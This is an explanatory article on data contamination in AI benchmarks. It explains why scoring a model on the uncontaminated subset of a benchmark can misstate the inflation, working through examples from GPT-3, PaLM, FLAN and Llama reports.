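# Scoring AI models on the uncontaminated part of a benchmark, and why the result is insufficient and hard to reproduce

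## What a clean-subset score is and what it assumes

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to measure AI models. MATH has 5,000 test problems from mathematics competitions, GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from open-source software projects. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. People use these scores to rank models and choose one for a job, and they increasingly consult them before putting a model into use.

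All of this assumes that the model has to work out the answers. But language models are trained on huge amounts of text, much of it copied from the web, where public benchmarks are also posted. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or equivalent text, in a model's training data. A model that was trained on a question and its answer may reproduce the answer from memory, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions of the same kind.

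Developers who suspect contamination in a finished model often search the training data for each benchmark item, set aside the items they find, and report the score on the rest. This is the clean-subset score. If it is close to the score on the whole benchmark, they usually conclude that contamination made little difference. That conclusion depends on three assumptions, and readers can't check any of them from the published scores alone.

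### How test questions reach the training data

Benchmark problems can get into a model's training data without anyone cheating. Anthropic described several ways this can happen in its April 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a model release) for Claude Mythos Preview. SWE-bench problems come from public code repositories, so their contents can turn up in any large collection of code. CharXiv, a test of chart reading, uses material such as figures from publicly available scientific papers. MMMU-Pro tests image understanding with material from university exams, textbooks and quiz sites, and Anthropic found a large fraction of its images in the training data. Most had come from textbooks, homework-help sites and bulk document collections that repackage the original material. Anthropic could not determine how much this had helped the model and left the MMMU-Pro score out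 of the system card.

Often only part of a benchmark leaks into a model's training data. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) explain how this happens in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*. The benchmark may draw on several sources, only some of which are in the training data. The training data may contain an older snapshot of a source that has since grown. Or the developer may have deleted some of the documents that contain the benchmark and missed others. Clean-subset scores are possible only when the leak is partial, because a benchmark that has leaked completely has no clean examples left to score.

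### Cleaning the data or sorting the benchmark

Before training, a developer can search the training data for benchmark items and delete whatever matches, which is called decontamination. In post-hoc contamination analysis, the developer instead leaves the training data unchanged and removes items from the benchmark after training.

Perfect decontamination would make the later sorting unnecessary, but it is hard to do well. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that rephrased questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, remained in the training data despite targeted efforts to remove them, as did official solutions and model-generated answers. The consequence is visible in one transcript, where the model reduces a competition problem to the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but then writes 237, the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic recommends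 that benchmark writers attach canary strings, unique runs of characters that let developers find and delete documents containing the benchmark. This method fails when the string is missing, as when someone retypes a question on a forum.

### The procedure

Post-hoc analysis starts by searching the training data for benchmark items, which requires a rule for what counts as a match. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) expresses this rule as a function b(x, x′) that equals 1 when two pieces of text count as the same item and 0 when they don't. A benchmark item x is contaminated if the training data contain at least one x′ with b(x, x′) = 1. This definition leaves the choice of b open, and most of the difficulty is in making that choice. Fu and colleagues also checked ten leading models in October 2024 and found that none of their developers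 had disclosed the training data, so in most cases only the developer can do the search.

In practice, b is nearly always a test of shared wording, because a training corpus can exceed a trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and searching for exact text takes little compute. The developer cuts each benchmark item into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and searches the corpus for each one. Outsiders can do the same for openly available corpora, and Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* publishes contamination rates from such searches.

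The developer then gives every item an overlap score between 0 and 1, commonly the fraction of the item's tokens that lie inside a matching n-gram. Suppose a question is 40 tokens long and one run of 13 tokens also occurs in the corpus. If n is 13, the overlap score is 13/40, or 0.325. If n is 20, the run is too short to match and the score is 0.

Items that exceed a chosen threshold then form the contaminated subset, and the others form the clean subset. With a threshold of 0.2, the 40-token question is in the contaminated subset if n is 13 and in the clean subset if n is 20. The match length, the mismatches allowed and the threshold make up the matching rule, and two sensible rules can split the same benchmark quite differently.

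Last, the developer rescores the model on the clean subset. This takes almost no extra work if the developer has kept the item-by-item results, since the new score is the average over the remaining items. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) defines estimated performance gain (EPG) as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the clean subset, and traces the measure back to OpenAI's 2020 report on GPT-3.

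*HRM-Text* (2026), which presents two small language models, contains a recent example. The team adapted a test from Meta's Llama models, used 20% of an item's tokens as a threshold, and ran the analysis with both n = 13 and n = 20. The larger model has about a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It showed a statistically significant effect of contamination on the reading benchmark DROP at n = 13 but not at n = 20. It scored 81.1 on 5,904 DROP items with no overlap at all, and the team concluded that exposure to test questions was unlikely to be driving its results. The 81.1 is a valid measurement of how the model does on those 5,904 items, but it is not necessarily the score the model would have had without any contamination.

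### What the subtraction measures

Let c be the contaminated share of the benchmark, A_C the model's score on the contaminated subset and A_U its score on the clean (uncontaminated) subset. The score on the whole benchmark is the weighted average cA_C + (1 − c)A_U. Taking away A_U leaves

EPG = c(A_C − A_U)

This compares one model's results on two different groups of questions. To know what contamination did to the score, one has to compare two models on the same questions: the actual model, and the model that the same training would have produced with the benchmark left out of the data. Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (Too) Easy*, define problematic contamination by just this comparison. The scores of the hypothetical model are the counterfactual scores, B_C on the contaminated subset and B_U on the clean one. The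 amount by which contamination raised the benchmark score is then

true inflation = c(A_C − B_C) + (1 − c)(A_U − B_U)

The developer can measure c, A_C and A_U. Nobody can measure B_C or B_U, because nobody has trained the model that would produce them. EPG still equals the true inflation if three things hold:

1. The labels are correct, so that the contaminated subset holds all the contaminated items and no others.
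2. The two subsets are equally difficult for a model that has seen neither, which means B_C = B_U.
3. Training on the contaminated items did nothing for the clean ones, which means A_U = B_U. In other words there was no within-benchmark generalization.

If A_U = B_U and B_U = B_C, then A_U can stand in for both counterfactual scores. The second part of the true inflation drops out, the first part becomes c(A_C − A_U), and that is EPG. With correct labels, subtracting one formula from the other also gives the size of the error when the remaining conditions fail:

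true inflation − EPG = (A_U − B_U) + c(B_U − B_C)

The first bracket is any gain on the clean items from training on the contaminated ones. Any such gain pushes EPG below the true figure. The other term is the difference in difficulty, scaled by the contaminated share, and it can push EPG in either direction. The two errors could cancel by chance if the contaminated items were easier by just the right amount.

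### Two benchmarks of 1,000 items

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and 400 of them are in a model's training data. The model scores 80% on those 400 and 65% on the other 600, for 71% overall. Without the benchmark in its training data, it would have scored 60% on both subsets. EPG, the overall score minus the clean-subset score, is 71 − 65 = 6 points, but the true inflation is 71 − 60 = 11 points.

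The missing 5 points are the improvement on the clean items, from 60% to 65%. The model never trained on those 600 questions, but it did train on 400 others with the same format and probably the same common topics and tricks. This can happen with real benchmarks. Dekoninck and colleagues found that training on half of a benchmark raised scores on the other half. EPG uses the clean subset as its baseline, so it doesn't count any gain that the clean subset shares.

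That gain is inflation if the score is used to compare models, which is usually a benchmark's purpose, even though the model does answer 65% of the unseen questions correctly. Suppose a rival never saw any of the 1,000 items and scores 62% on both subsets. It loses 62 to 65 on the clean subset, but would have won 62 to 60 if the benchmark had been kept out of both models' training data. Palavalli and colleagues don't regard practice on related datasets as contamination, and nobody should penalise a model for learning algebra from a separate book of exercises, but the 400 items here belong to the benchmark itself.

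Significance tests don't reveal the problem either. Singh and colleagues divide EPG by a standard error, σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the item results on the full benchmark and N is the number of clean items. In this example the standard error is about 1.9 points, so an EPG of 6 is more than three standard errors from zero, and a developer would be right to take it seriously. The 5 missing points aren't due to noise, so they would still be missing if the benchmark were ten times as large.

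Now suppose the contaminated items are the harder ones. Without contamination, the model would have scored 50% on those 400 and 65% on the other 600, or 59% overall. After training on the 400, it scores 65% on them and still scores 65% on the rest. The whole benchmark and the clean subset both come out at 65%, so EPG is 0 and a developer would report no effect, even though contamination inflated the overall score by 6 points. Memorization raised the score on the harder items to match the score on the easier ones, which removed the difference that EPG is supposed to measure.

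EPG can just as easily be too high. If the contaminated items are easier, say 75% against 65%, and contamination had no effect, EPG is 4 points, although the true inflation is 0. There is no particular reason to expect equal difficulty, since questions that many websites have copied are probably not a random sample of the benchmark. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) points out that exposed and unexposed items may differ in difficulty, format, popularity or the amount of related training material.

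Wrong labels are another source of error. Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 items are in the training data, that the model scores 80% on them and 60% on the others, and that it would have scored 60% on everything without contamination. The two subsets are then equally difficult, and having seen the 400 items doesn't help the model on the rest. If the search finds only 200 of the 400, the "clean" subset has 800 items, a quarter of which the model has seen, and its score is 65% instead of 60%. EPG is then 3 points, while the true inflation is 8. This is a realistic worry, since Singh and colleagues acknowledge that text matching can't detect paraphrases of benchmark items. Falsely flagged items matter less, provided they are no easier or harder than the other clean items, because losing them only makes the clean subset smaller.

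The same published scores are consistent with very different amounts of inflation. In the earlier example, the model scores 80% on the 400 flagged items and 65% on the rest. If the flagged items were easier and the model would have scored 80% on them without contamination, the inflation is 0. If it would have scored 65% on both subsets, the inflation is 6 points, which matches the EPG. If it would have scored 60% on both, the inflation is 11 points.

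### Training the model twice

Causal contamination analysis measures the counterfactual scores directly. Researchers train two models in the same way, except that only one has the benchmark items in its training data, then test both on the same questions. Because both models answer every item, the method doesn't need to assume that clean and contaminated items are equally difficult. It also captures gains from both memorized answers and practice on neighbouring items, since the model trained without the benchmark had neither.

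Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained separate models from scratch on data containing from 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to 10 copies, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline, and at around 100 copies their scores jumped to the ceiling. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them. This is weak evidence against any generalization, because these models solved practically no MATH problems they hadn't seen, and a model that can't do the mathematics at all has little basis for generalizing.

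The models were that weak because training them was expensive. Each dose of contamination needed its own training run at each model size, and Schaeffer and colleagues went no higher than 344 million parameters. The largest model to which Singh and colleagues applied post-hoc analysis, Meta's Llama 1 65B, has about 190 times as many. Results from small models also don't reliably apply to larger ones. In about half of the combinations of model and benchmark that Singh and colleagues examined, larger models seemed to benefit more from contamination, but on some other benchmarks smaller ones seemed to.

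Developers still use clean-subset scores because the method works on the finished model at its full size and needs no second training run. Singh and colleagues describe the method as correlational, but they also note that it lets researchers try many definitions of contamination in a single experiment. If the search for contaminated examples flags nearly all or nearly none of the benchmark, one side of the comparison has too little data to give a clear result.

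Some researchers have looked for causal designs that need less computing. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted the answers to questions from seven benchmarks into a single training run, with different numbers of repetitions for different groups of questions. The single run saves a great deal of computing, but the comparison is again between different questions. After further training, the effect was still significant for the groups with the most repetitions (144) and the fewest, but not for the groups in between. That pattern makes little sense as a result of contamination, and the team suspected that the groups of questions differed systematically to begin with. So the assumption of equal difficulty can fail even when researchers choose which questions go into the training data.

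Singh's *LeakScale* experiment avoids this by swapping the groups. It uses 2,048 newly written sets of programming tasks and two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. Each adapter trains on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so every task has one score from an adapter that saw its answer and one from an adapter that did not. Across two models and two kinds of programming task, exposure raised accuracy by between 3.22 and 10.66 percentage points. Each task had four options, and nobody could derive the correct one from the question, so training on one half could not help with the other. Accuracy on unexposed tasks stayed at about 25%, the level of guessing. The design gives a clean estimate of the effect of seeing an answer, but only by excluding within-benchmark generalization from the start.

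## GPT-3 and PaLM: the first large clean-subset reports

OpenAI ran a small version of this analysis in 2019 on GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI searched the training data for 8-word sequences from common test sets and found an average overlap of 3.2%, as Ravaut, Ding and colleagues recount in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024). GPT-2 did somewhat better on the overlapping text, but there was too little of it to change the reported results much.

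GPT-3's model size and training data were both about a hundred times larger than GPT-2's, and much of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which made contamination more likely. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) expected to find a lot of contamination and did, but they concluded in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it made little difference to most scores.

### A clean-up that failed

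The GPT-3 team originally planned to decontaminate the training data. Before training, they searched for every run of 13 words that the training data shared with a benchmark's development or test set. They cut each run out of the training document, together with a window of 200 characters around it, and discarded any leftover piece shorter than 200 characters. If this split a document into more than 10 pieces, they deleted all of it. An earlier version deleted a whole document after a single match, but this removed too many books. For example, a novel would be deleted if a test item taken from Wikipedia quoted one line of it.

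The team made an exception for runs that matched more than 10 training documents. Most of these were stock phrases or legal boilerplate, which a language model ought to learn. A test question copied on a dozen websites would also have been exempt.

A bug stopped the filter from working on long documents such as books. The team only discovered this when they checked the overlaps afterwards. By then, retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much, so they used the clean-subset comparison instead.

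### A rule meant to over-flag

For each benchmark, the team set the match length N to the 5th percentile of item length in words, so that nearly all items were long enough to contain a match. They kept N at 8 or above, because shorter runs of words match by accident, and at 13 or below, to save computing. Word puzzles were an exception, with N as low as 2. An item went into the contaminated subset if it shared at least one run of N words with any document in the corpus, ignoring case and punctuation.

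This rule is deliberately broad, because wrongly flagging a clean example does less harm than missing a contaminated one. Brown and colleagues also searched all of their filtered Common Crawl data, although GPT-3 trained on only about 40% of it, so some matches were with pages not used in training.

The appendix gives results for 42 test sets. The search flagged more than half of the items in nine of them, and more than 90% in three. On 27 of the 42, the clean-subset score was within 1% of the full score, and the size of the shift had no visible relation to the share of flagged items. The selected results below are percentages correct, except for reading comprehension and translation. The three reading-comprehension sets (QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP) use F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Translation uses BLEU, which measures similarity to a reference translation.

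| Benchmark | Items | Flagged | Score on flagged | Score on clean | Score on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 7,353 | 7,315 | 44.3 | 54.1 | 44.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 11,873 | 11,136 | 69.9 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| DROP | 9,536 | 8,898 | 37.0 | 29.5 | 36.5 |
| Winograd | 273 | 164 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 88.6 |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 2,209 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 526 | 89.9 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| German to English | 2,999 | 739 | 47.4 | 40.8 | 43.0 |
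| Anagrams 2 | 10,000 | 705 | 76.2 | 37.4 | 40.2 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 152 | 86.2 | 79.2 | 79.3 |

The 27 near-zero shifts are weaker evidence than they seem, because in 12 of those test sets the search had flagged fewer than a tenth of the items, and removing so few could hardly have changed the score. For example, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short text, GPT-3 did 7 points better on the flagged items, but only 152 of the 10,042 items were flagged, so removing them changed the overall score by just 0.1. Such a small change is reassuring only if the search found nearly all the contaminated items.

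LAMBADA is better evidence for the team's conclusion. The task is to predict the last word of a passage. The search flagged 43% of the benchmark, and a manual check found that much of the contamination was real, yet GPT-3 scored only 0.4 points lower on the clean subset than on the whole benchmark. But GPT-3 answered in a fill-in-the-blank format, so it couldn't simply continue a passage it had memorized.

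Some benchmarks had no usable clean subset. Four language-modelling tests built from Wikipedia, plus the Children's Book Test, were almost entirely in GPT-3's training data, so the team dropped them despite having planned to report the results. Penn Treebank became the main language-modelling test because it was old enough to be unaffected.

### Finding the passage is different from finding the answer

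The most heavily flagged benchmarks in the table are reading-comprehension tests. Each item is a passage, often from Wikipedia, and a question about it. When the team inspected matches by hand, they always found the passage in the training data but never the question and its answer.

The model gets the passage during the test anyway, so having read it before may only help it know the subject a little better. It still has to work out what the question is asking and find the answer, steps it can skip if it has read the question and answer together. The matching rule treats both cases alike, so a benchmark can be 94% "contaminated" even if no answers leaked. Ravaut and colleagues omit this explanation when they describe QuAC and SQuAD 2.0 as nearly entirely contaminated in their survey.

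Google found the same pattern a year later with FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reused OpenAI's method and match lengths. In DROP, 99.6% of the overlapping items matched only in the passage, and none matched in both question and answer. In SQuAD 2.0, five of more than 11,000 matched in both.

*Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much it helps to have seen only the passages, using small GPT-2 models trained from scratch. A model that had never seen the SQuAD test items got an F1 of 9.07. Adding the passages to its training data raised this to 9.78, and adding the questions and answers as well raised it to 11.45. These are very weak models, with 124 million parameters, and I would not expect the exact gains to carry over to GPT-3. But the result supports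 OpenAI's reading that passage overlap is the milder problem, and suggests that its effect isn't quite zero.

### Easier questions or remembered ones

In each PIQA item, the model picks which of two methods would work for an everyday physical task. GPT-3 scored 89.9% on the flagged items and 79.3% on the others. Since the flagged items made up 28.6% of the benchmark, EPG is 0.286 × 10.6, or about 3 points, which is usually read as the amount by which contamination inflated the score.

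Brown and colleagues doubted that memorization explained the drop. OpenAI had collected its training data before PIQA's test set came out, and the answers to that set were secret, so the benchmark could not have leaked. But the training data did include some of the web pages that crowdworkers used when writing the questions. The team saw a similar drop in a model 25 times smaller, which should have been much worse at memorizing. They suspected that questions copied from web pages were easier. They couldn't prove it, so they published the PIQA score with an asterisk.

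The small model is a sensible but inconclusive check. A model 25 times smaller than GPT-3 still has about 7 billion parameters, enough to memorize some web pages. Memorization also doesn't necessarily help larger models more. Singh and colleagues found that smaller models appeared to gain more on some benchmarks, including PIQA, but they also relied on EPG, so a difference in difficulty could have produced the same pattern.

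The anagram results are a much clearer case of unequal difficulty. GPT-3 solved 76.2% of the flagged items in one anagram task and only 37.4% of the rest. The matches were mostly trivial puzzles in which the word was hardly scrambled, or palindromes such as "kayak", which reads the same when reversed, rather than real solutions in the training data. Removing these easy items made the test harder, which produced a gap that could be mistaken for massive leakage.

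German translation had a similar problem. The flagged sentences scored 6.6 BLEU points higher than the clean ones, but the matches that the team inspected were mostly fragments of news in one language, and none included both a sentence and its translation. Perhaps widely reported events are easier to translate, or having seen one side of the pair helps a little. The score difference is consistent with either explanation.

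A retraining experiment provides a more direct test for HellaSwag. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on building better training datasets, a 7-billion-parameter model had similar full and clean-subset scores on most benchmarks, but HellaSwag was a notable exception. Such a gap would normally count as a sign of contamination. But when the team removed the overlapping HellaSwag examples from the training data and retrained the model, its score did not fall, so memorization of those examples probably didn't cause the gap.

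The most likely explanation is that the questions come from different sources. Some HellaSwag items come from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and others from ActivityNet, a collection of video descriptions. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, reports that models do better on the WikiHow items. A search of web text is presumably also more likely to match a how-to article than a video caption. If so, the flagged and clean subsets contain different mixtures of the two kinds of question, and a model would score differently on them even if it had seen none of the questions. Training on more WikiHow text could still explain part of the gap, since practice with that kind of article would also help.

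### How far OpenAI's caveat goes

The GPT-3 paper already warned that the clean subset might not come from the same distribution as the whole benchmark. If the clean items are easier, that could cancel out the effect of memorization, as in the earlier example where EPG was 0.

The team thought this unlikely because so many benchmarks had shifts close to zero and the small models showed much the same shifts as the large one. I think the first argument is a good one, since the same cancellation on a dozen unrelated benchmarks would be quite a coincidence. But it is weak evidence about any particular benchmark, where cancellation could happen by chance, and there were reasons to doubt that the two subsets were equally difficult for PIQA, German translation and the anagrams.

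The argument also can't rule out within-benchmark generalization, which would raise the flagged and clean scores together. No coincidence is needed for that.

### When the clean subset is tiny

Over-flagging can leave very few items to score. Only 38 of QuAC's 7,353 items remained, and GPT-3 scored almost 10 points higher on them than on the whole test. With 38 items, the standard error (σ/√N, as before) can be as large as 8 points, so a difference of 10 is unremarkable and doesn't show that contamination made the model worse.

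FLAN's search left only 14 clean items in the first round of ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The model got 8 right, or 57.1%, against 48.1% on the full set. One more wrong answer would have lowered the clean score to 50%. OpenAI's search had flagged just 20% of the same test. The FLAN team thought their search might have flagged more because their copy of Wikipedia was newer and could include the passages the test's writers had worked from.

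DROP is more complicated because its clean subset was small and unusual. GPT-3 scored 7 points lower on the 638 clean items than on the whole benchmark. By the same formula, the standard error is at most 2 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation. However, that formula treats the items as independent, while DROP asks several questions about each passage and a match in the passage flags all of them. The 638 items are therefore worth fewer than 638 independent ones. OpenAI found no leaked answers and attributed the lower score to the clean 6% coming from a slightly different distribution. FLAN used the same match length but had only 61 clean DROP items, and its score shifted in the opposite direction, to 10.6 points *higher* on the clean items.

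Noise can also hide real contamination. The Winograd test asks what a pronoun refers to, and OpenAI confirmed by hand that 132 of its 273 problems were in GPT-3's training data, although in a different format. (The paper's main text gives the flagged share as 45%, but the counts in its appendix work out to 60%.) The clean-subset score was 2.4 points lower than the full score. With 109 clean items, the standard error is about 3 points, so the drop could easily be chance, and a real effect of that size would be hard to detect. OpenAI was right to mark the Winograd result with an asterisk because the manual check had found contamination.

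No statistical method can fix this afterwards. Later developers have sometimes reported no number. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), for example, Meta left out benchmarks whose clean or contaminated subset had too few examples.

### PaLM asks for more overlap

In 2022, Chowdhery and colleagues at Google used a stricter definition of contamination for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. They counted an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams appeared somewhere in the training data, as Jiang and colleagues explain.

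A 40-word question contains 33 overlapping 8-grams. If 13 consecutive words of it also appeared on a web page, a 13-word version of OpenAI's rule would flag the question. But those 13 words cover only 6 of the 33 8-grams, or 18%, so the question would be clean under PaLM's rule. To reach PaLM's 70% threshold with a single run, the page would have to repeat 31 consecutive words of the 40. This threshold avoids flagging many accidental matches, but it also lets through a question that has had half its text copied word for word.

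The PaLM team chose 10 benchmarks that were at risk of contamination because of how their creators had built them, and split each into a clean and a contaminated subset. The benchmarks included the trivia test TriviaQA, the science questions of ARC, and several that OpenAI had examined, such as LAMBADA, Winograd and SQuAD 2.0. According to Singh and colleagues, between 20% and 85% of the items were contaminated. EPG ranged from about −5.8 to 3.5 points for the largest model and from −0.6 to 4.4 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A negative figure means the model did better on the clean subset.

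The PaLM team concluded, like OpenAI, that the gaps were mostly small. But they ranged from −5.8 to 3.5 points, which is not that small when a few points can separate competing models. Contamination is also an unlikely cause of a large negative gap, so at least some of these figures must reflect noise or unequal difficulty. CB, one of the 10 benchmarks, has only 56 validation items. If the search flagged at least 20% of them, each remaining answer was worth more than 2 points.

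### What later developers took from this

The two reports made contamination look common but mostly harmless, and made the clean-subset score look like an easy and sufficient check. FLAN's developers followed OpenAI's procedure and repeated both its conclusion and its caveats. In 2023, OpenAI used another matching rule for GPT-4 and judged that contamination had very little effect on the results. By 2024, Jiang and colleagues were criticising model reports for taking similar scores on the two subsets to show that a model was robust to contamination.

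That is a stronger claim than the GPT-3 paper made. Brown and colleagues had concluded that either their search greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect. If the search did overestimate it, the small shifts in score mostly show the effect of removing questions that had never leaked, and are very weak evidence about questions that had.

After comparing several matching rules, Singh and colleagues raised a third possibility, that the searches for GPT-3 and PaLM may have missed many contaminated items. Even a rule designed to over-flag, as OpenAI's was, can miss contamination. It can flag one question because its source passage is on Wikipedia and miss another because someone changed one word in every dozen.

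## Llama 1 to Llama 3: the result depends on the matching rule

Under the GPT-3 and PaLM rules, every changed word splits a match in two. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) tolerates some changes. It counts a token as contaminated if the token lies in a run of at least 10 tokens that also occurs in the training data. After the first 10 tokens, the two texts may differ in up to four places. An item's overlap score is the share of its tokens that are contaminated.

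Meta then sorted each benchmark's items into four overlapping groups by contamination score: "clean" (below 20%), "not clean" (20% or more), "not dirty" (below 80%) and "dirty" (80% or more). An item at 50%, for example, was both "not clean" and "not dirty". Meta would accept that contamination had helped a model only if the model did both worse on the clean items than on the rest and better on the dirty items than on the rest.

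This is a sensible safeguard against chance, but it doesn't account for unequal difficulty. If questions copied all over the web tend to be easier, difficulty falls steadily as overlap rises, and a model that has memorized nothing will still show both differences.

Meta found a benefit from contamination only on HellaSwag and MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The benefit on MMLU came mainly from the humanities questions. Singh and colleagues' overview of earlier reports lists estimated gains of 0.9 to 3.1 points on these two tests for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. It lists zero gain on five others, including HumanEval (164 programming problems) and Big Bench Hard (23 difficult tasks, from sorting words to evaluating logical expressions).

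### Four rules on the same question

Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, compared four matching rules on 13 benchmarks in November 2024. They tested four sizes of Llama 1, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models. They could search the training data of both families. For multiple-choice tests, they attached the correct answer to the question before searching.

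Take a 40-token question that shares a run of 12 tokens with one web page and a separate run of 9 tokens with another, and let n be 8. The four rules score it as follows:

- Token-match counts all tokens inside any match, which gives 21/40, or 0.53.
- Ngram-match, modelled on PaLM's rule, counts 8-grams instead. The question contains 33 of them, and 7 lie inside the two runs, so the score is 0.21.
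- Token-extend, modelled on Llama 2's rule, counts tokens but can continue a match past a few mismatches. With no mismatches allowed, it also gives 0.53.
- Longest-match, which the team introduced, counts only the longest single run. The score is 12/40, or 0.30.

With a threshold of 0.25, this question would be contaminated under three of the rules and clean under the other.

### Choosing a threshold by the gain it produces

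Singh and colleagues had no list of truly contaminated items to check the rules against, so they assumed that a good rule finds questions on which the model has an advantage. A better rule should therefore give a larger EPG. A talk on *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* similarly argues that a definition of training-set membership should match the consequences people care about.

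Their method, ConTAM, plots EPG against the share of the benchmark that a rule flags. A lower threshold flags more items, so it falls further right on the curve. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. A strict threshold flags the 100 questions with the most overlap, and the model got 90 of those right. Its clean-subset score is 610 out of 900, or 67.8%, so EPG is 2.2 points. A looser threshold also flags the next 100 questions, of which the model got only 50 right. The clean-subset score rises to 560 out of 800, or 70%, and EPG drops to 0.

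Singh and colleagues interpret a rising curve as the rule finding more contaminated items, and a falling one as the rule adding false positives (clean items flagged by mistake). But the curve is calculated only from right and wrong answers, so it rises whenever the model did better on the newly flagged questions than on those still in the clean subset, whatever the reason.

Choosing the threshold with the largest EPG would often select a tiny clean subset whose score is far from the average by luck. The team therefore chose the threshold with the largest z-score, which is EPG divided by its standard error. If two thresholds give the same EPG, the one that flags fewer items has the larger z-score, because its larger clean subset gives a smaller standard error.

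Picking the best of many thresholds and rules makes a chance result more likely to look significant. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also looking at the whole curve. Their standard error, σ/√N, is also a little too large, because the clean subset is part of the benchmark it is compared with. If half of the items are clean, random flagging would produce differences about 30% smaller than the formula implies. These two errors work in opposite directions and matter mostly for results near the cut-off. On Big Bench Hard, the average best z-score under longest-match was 12.1, much too high for either error to explain.

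### Larger estimates than developers had reported

Longest-match gave a significant gain in 54 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other rules. The 70 combinations cover ten benchmarks and leave out three on which no rule gave a significant result for any model. With those three included, longest-match gave a significant gain in 54 of 91 combinations.

One of those three, a test of cause and effect called COPA, has only 100 questions. The rules flagged up to about half of them as contaminated, with no measurable gain in score. But a clean subset of 50 questions has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so the method could easily miss a real effect of 10 points.

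For the largest Llama 1 model, EPG was 18 points on HumanEval, 25 on Big Bench Hard, and at least 10 on each of HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The Pythia models had much smaller gains, between about 2 and 8 points. Llama 2's developers had reported no gain on HumanEval or Big Bench Hard. Llama 2 had different training data, so both findings could be true, but it would be surprising if such large effects had disappeared in one generation. Singh and colleagues think that earlier reports underestimated the effect because they used poorly chosen matching rules.

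The two largest estimates deserve different amounts of confidence. The average best z-score on HumanEval was only 2.6. If the largest model was close to that average, the standard error of its 18-point estimate was about 7, and the plausible range is about 4 to 32 points. A large effect is at least possible on this benchmark, since Singh and colleagues list a gain of 14.6 points for Gemini 1.5, which Google measured by training the model further on reformatted copies of the HumanEval problems.

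Big Bench Hard has about 5,000 questions, so noise is a much smaller concern, but differences in difficulty are a bigger one. Its 23 tasks vary greatly in difficulty, and questions within a task often share their wording. A text search can therefore flag most of one task and little of another, and EPG would then partly compare an easy task with a hard one. Calculating EPG within each task would remove this problem.

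The thresholds behind these results are also very low. For the largest Llama 1 model, the best threshold was 0.05 on Big Bench Hard and 0.10 on HumanEval. A single shared run of 8 tokens in a 150-token question is enough to pass 0.05, so many such matches must be far from a copy of the question.

One of the team's examples comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It asks how many wheels are left over after someone assembles 57 cars and 73 motorcycles. The longest match in the training data was a fragment containing "cars and 73 motorcycles", preceded by the number 84, which gave the question an overlap score of 0.115. Only the two larger of the four Llama 1 models solved the problem, and the team took this as a sign that the match was real contamination.

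That seems a weak basis for the label. The fragment has a different number of cars, so the answer to any problem it came from would probably be different, and larger models solve more mathematics problems in general. The thresholds also varied by model, at 0.10 and 0.11 for the two larger models and 0.12 for the smaller ones. The same question, with the same match in the same training data, can therefore count as contaminated for a large model and clean for a small one, because the label depends on whether the match appears to help that model rather than on whether the text is in the training data.

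### Why one long match worked better than many short ones

Token-match can give a question a high overlap score even if the question was never in the training data, because it adds up matches from unrelated pages that each contain only a few of the question's words in a row. Stock phrases raise the score further, particularly in mathematics problems and in tests built from templates, where strings such as "is to the left of the red ball" recur. Longest-match counts only the longest matching run, and a single long run is better evidence that the question itself was in the training data.

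The difference was clearest on reasoning tests. Only longest-match showed a significant gain on GSM8K, MATH or MBPP (a set of basic Python exercises), and only for Llama 1 models. The most lenient settings flagged up to about 90% of these benchmarks in Pythia's training data too, but with no significant EPG. ConTAM counts those matches as false positives, but Singh and colleagues note that the questions may really have been in the data and the Pythia models too weak to benefit.

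HellaSwag and PIQA were exceptions, where the rules that add up fragments usually did better. The evaluation picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Singh and colleagues suggest that training on any part of the correct answer, even in an unrelated document, raises that probability. They doubt that such matches should count as contamination.

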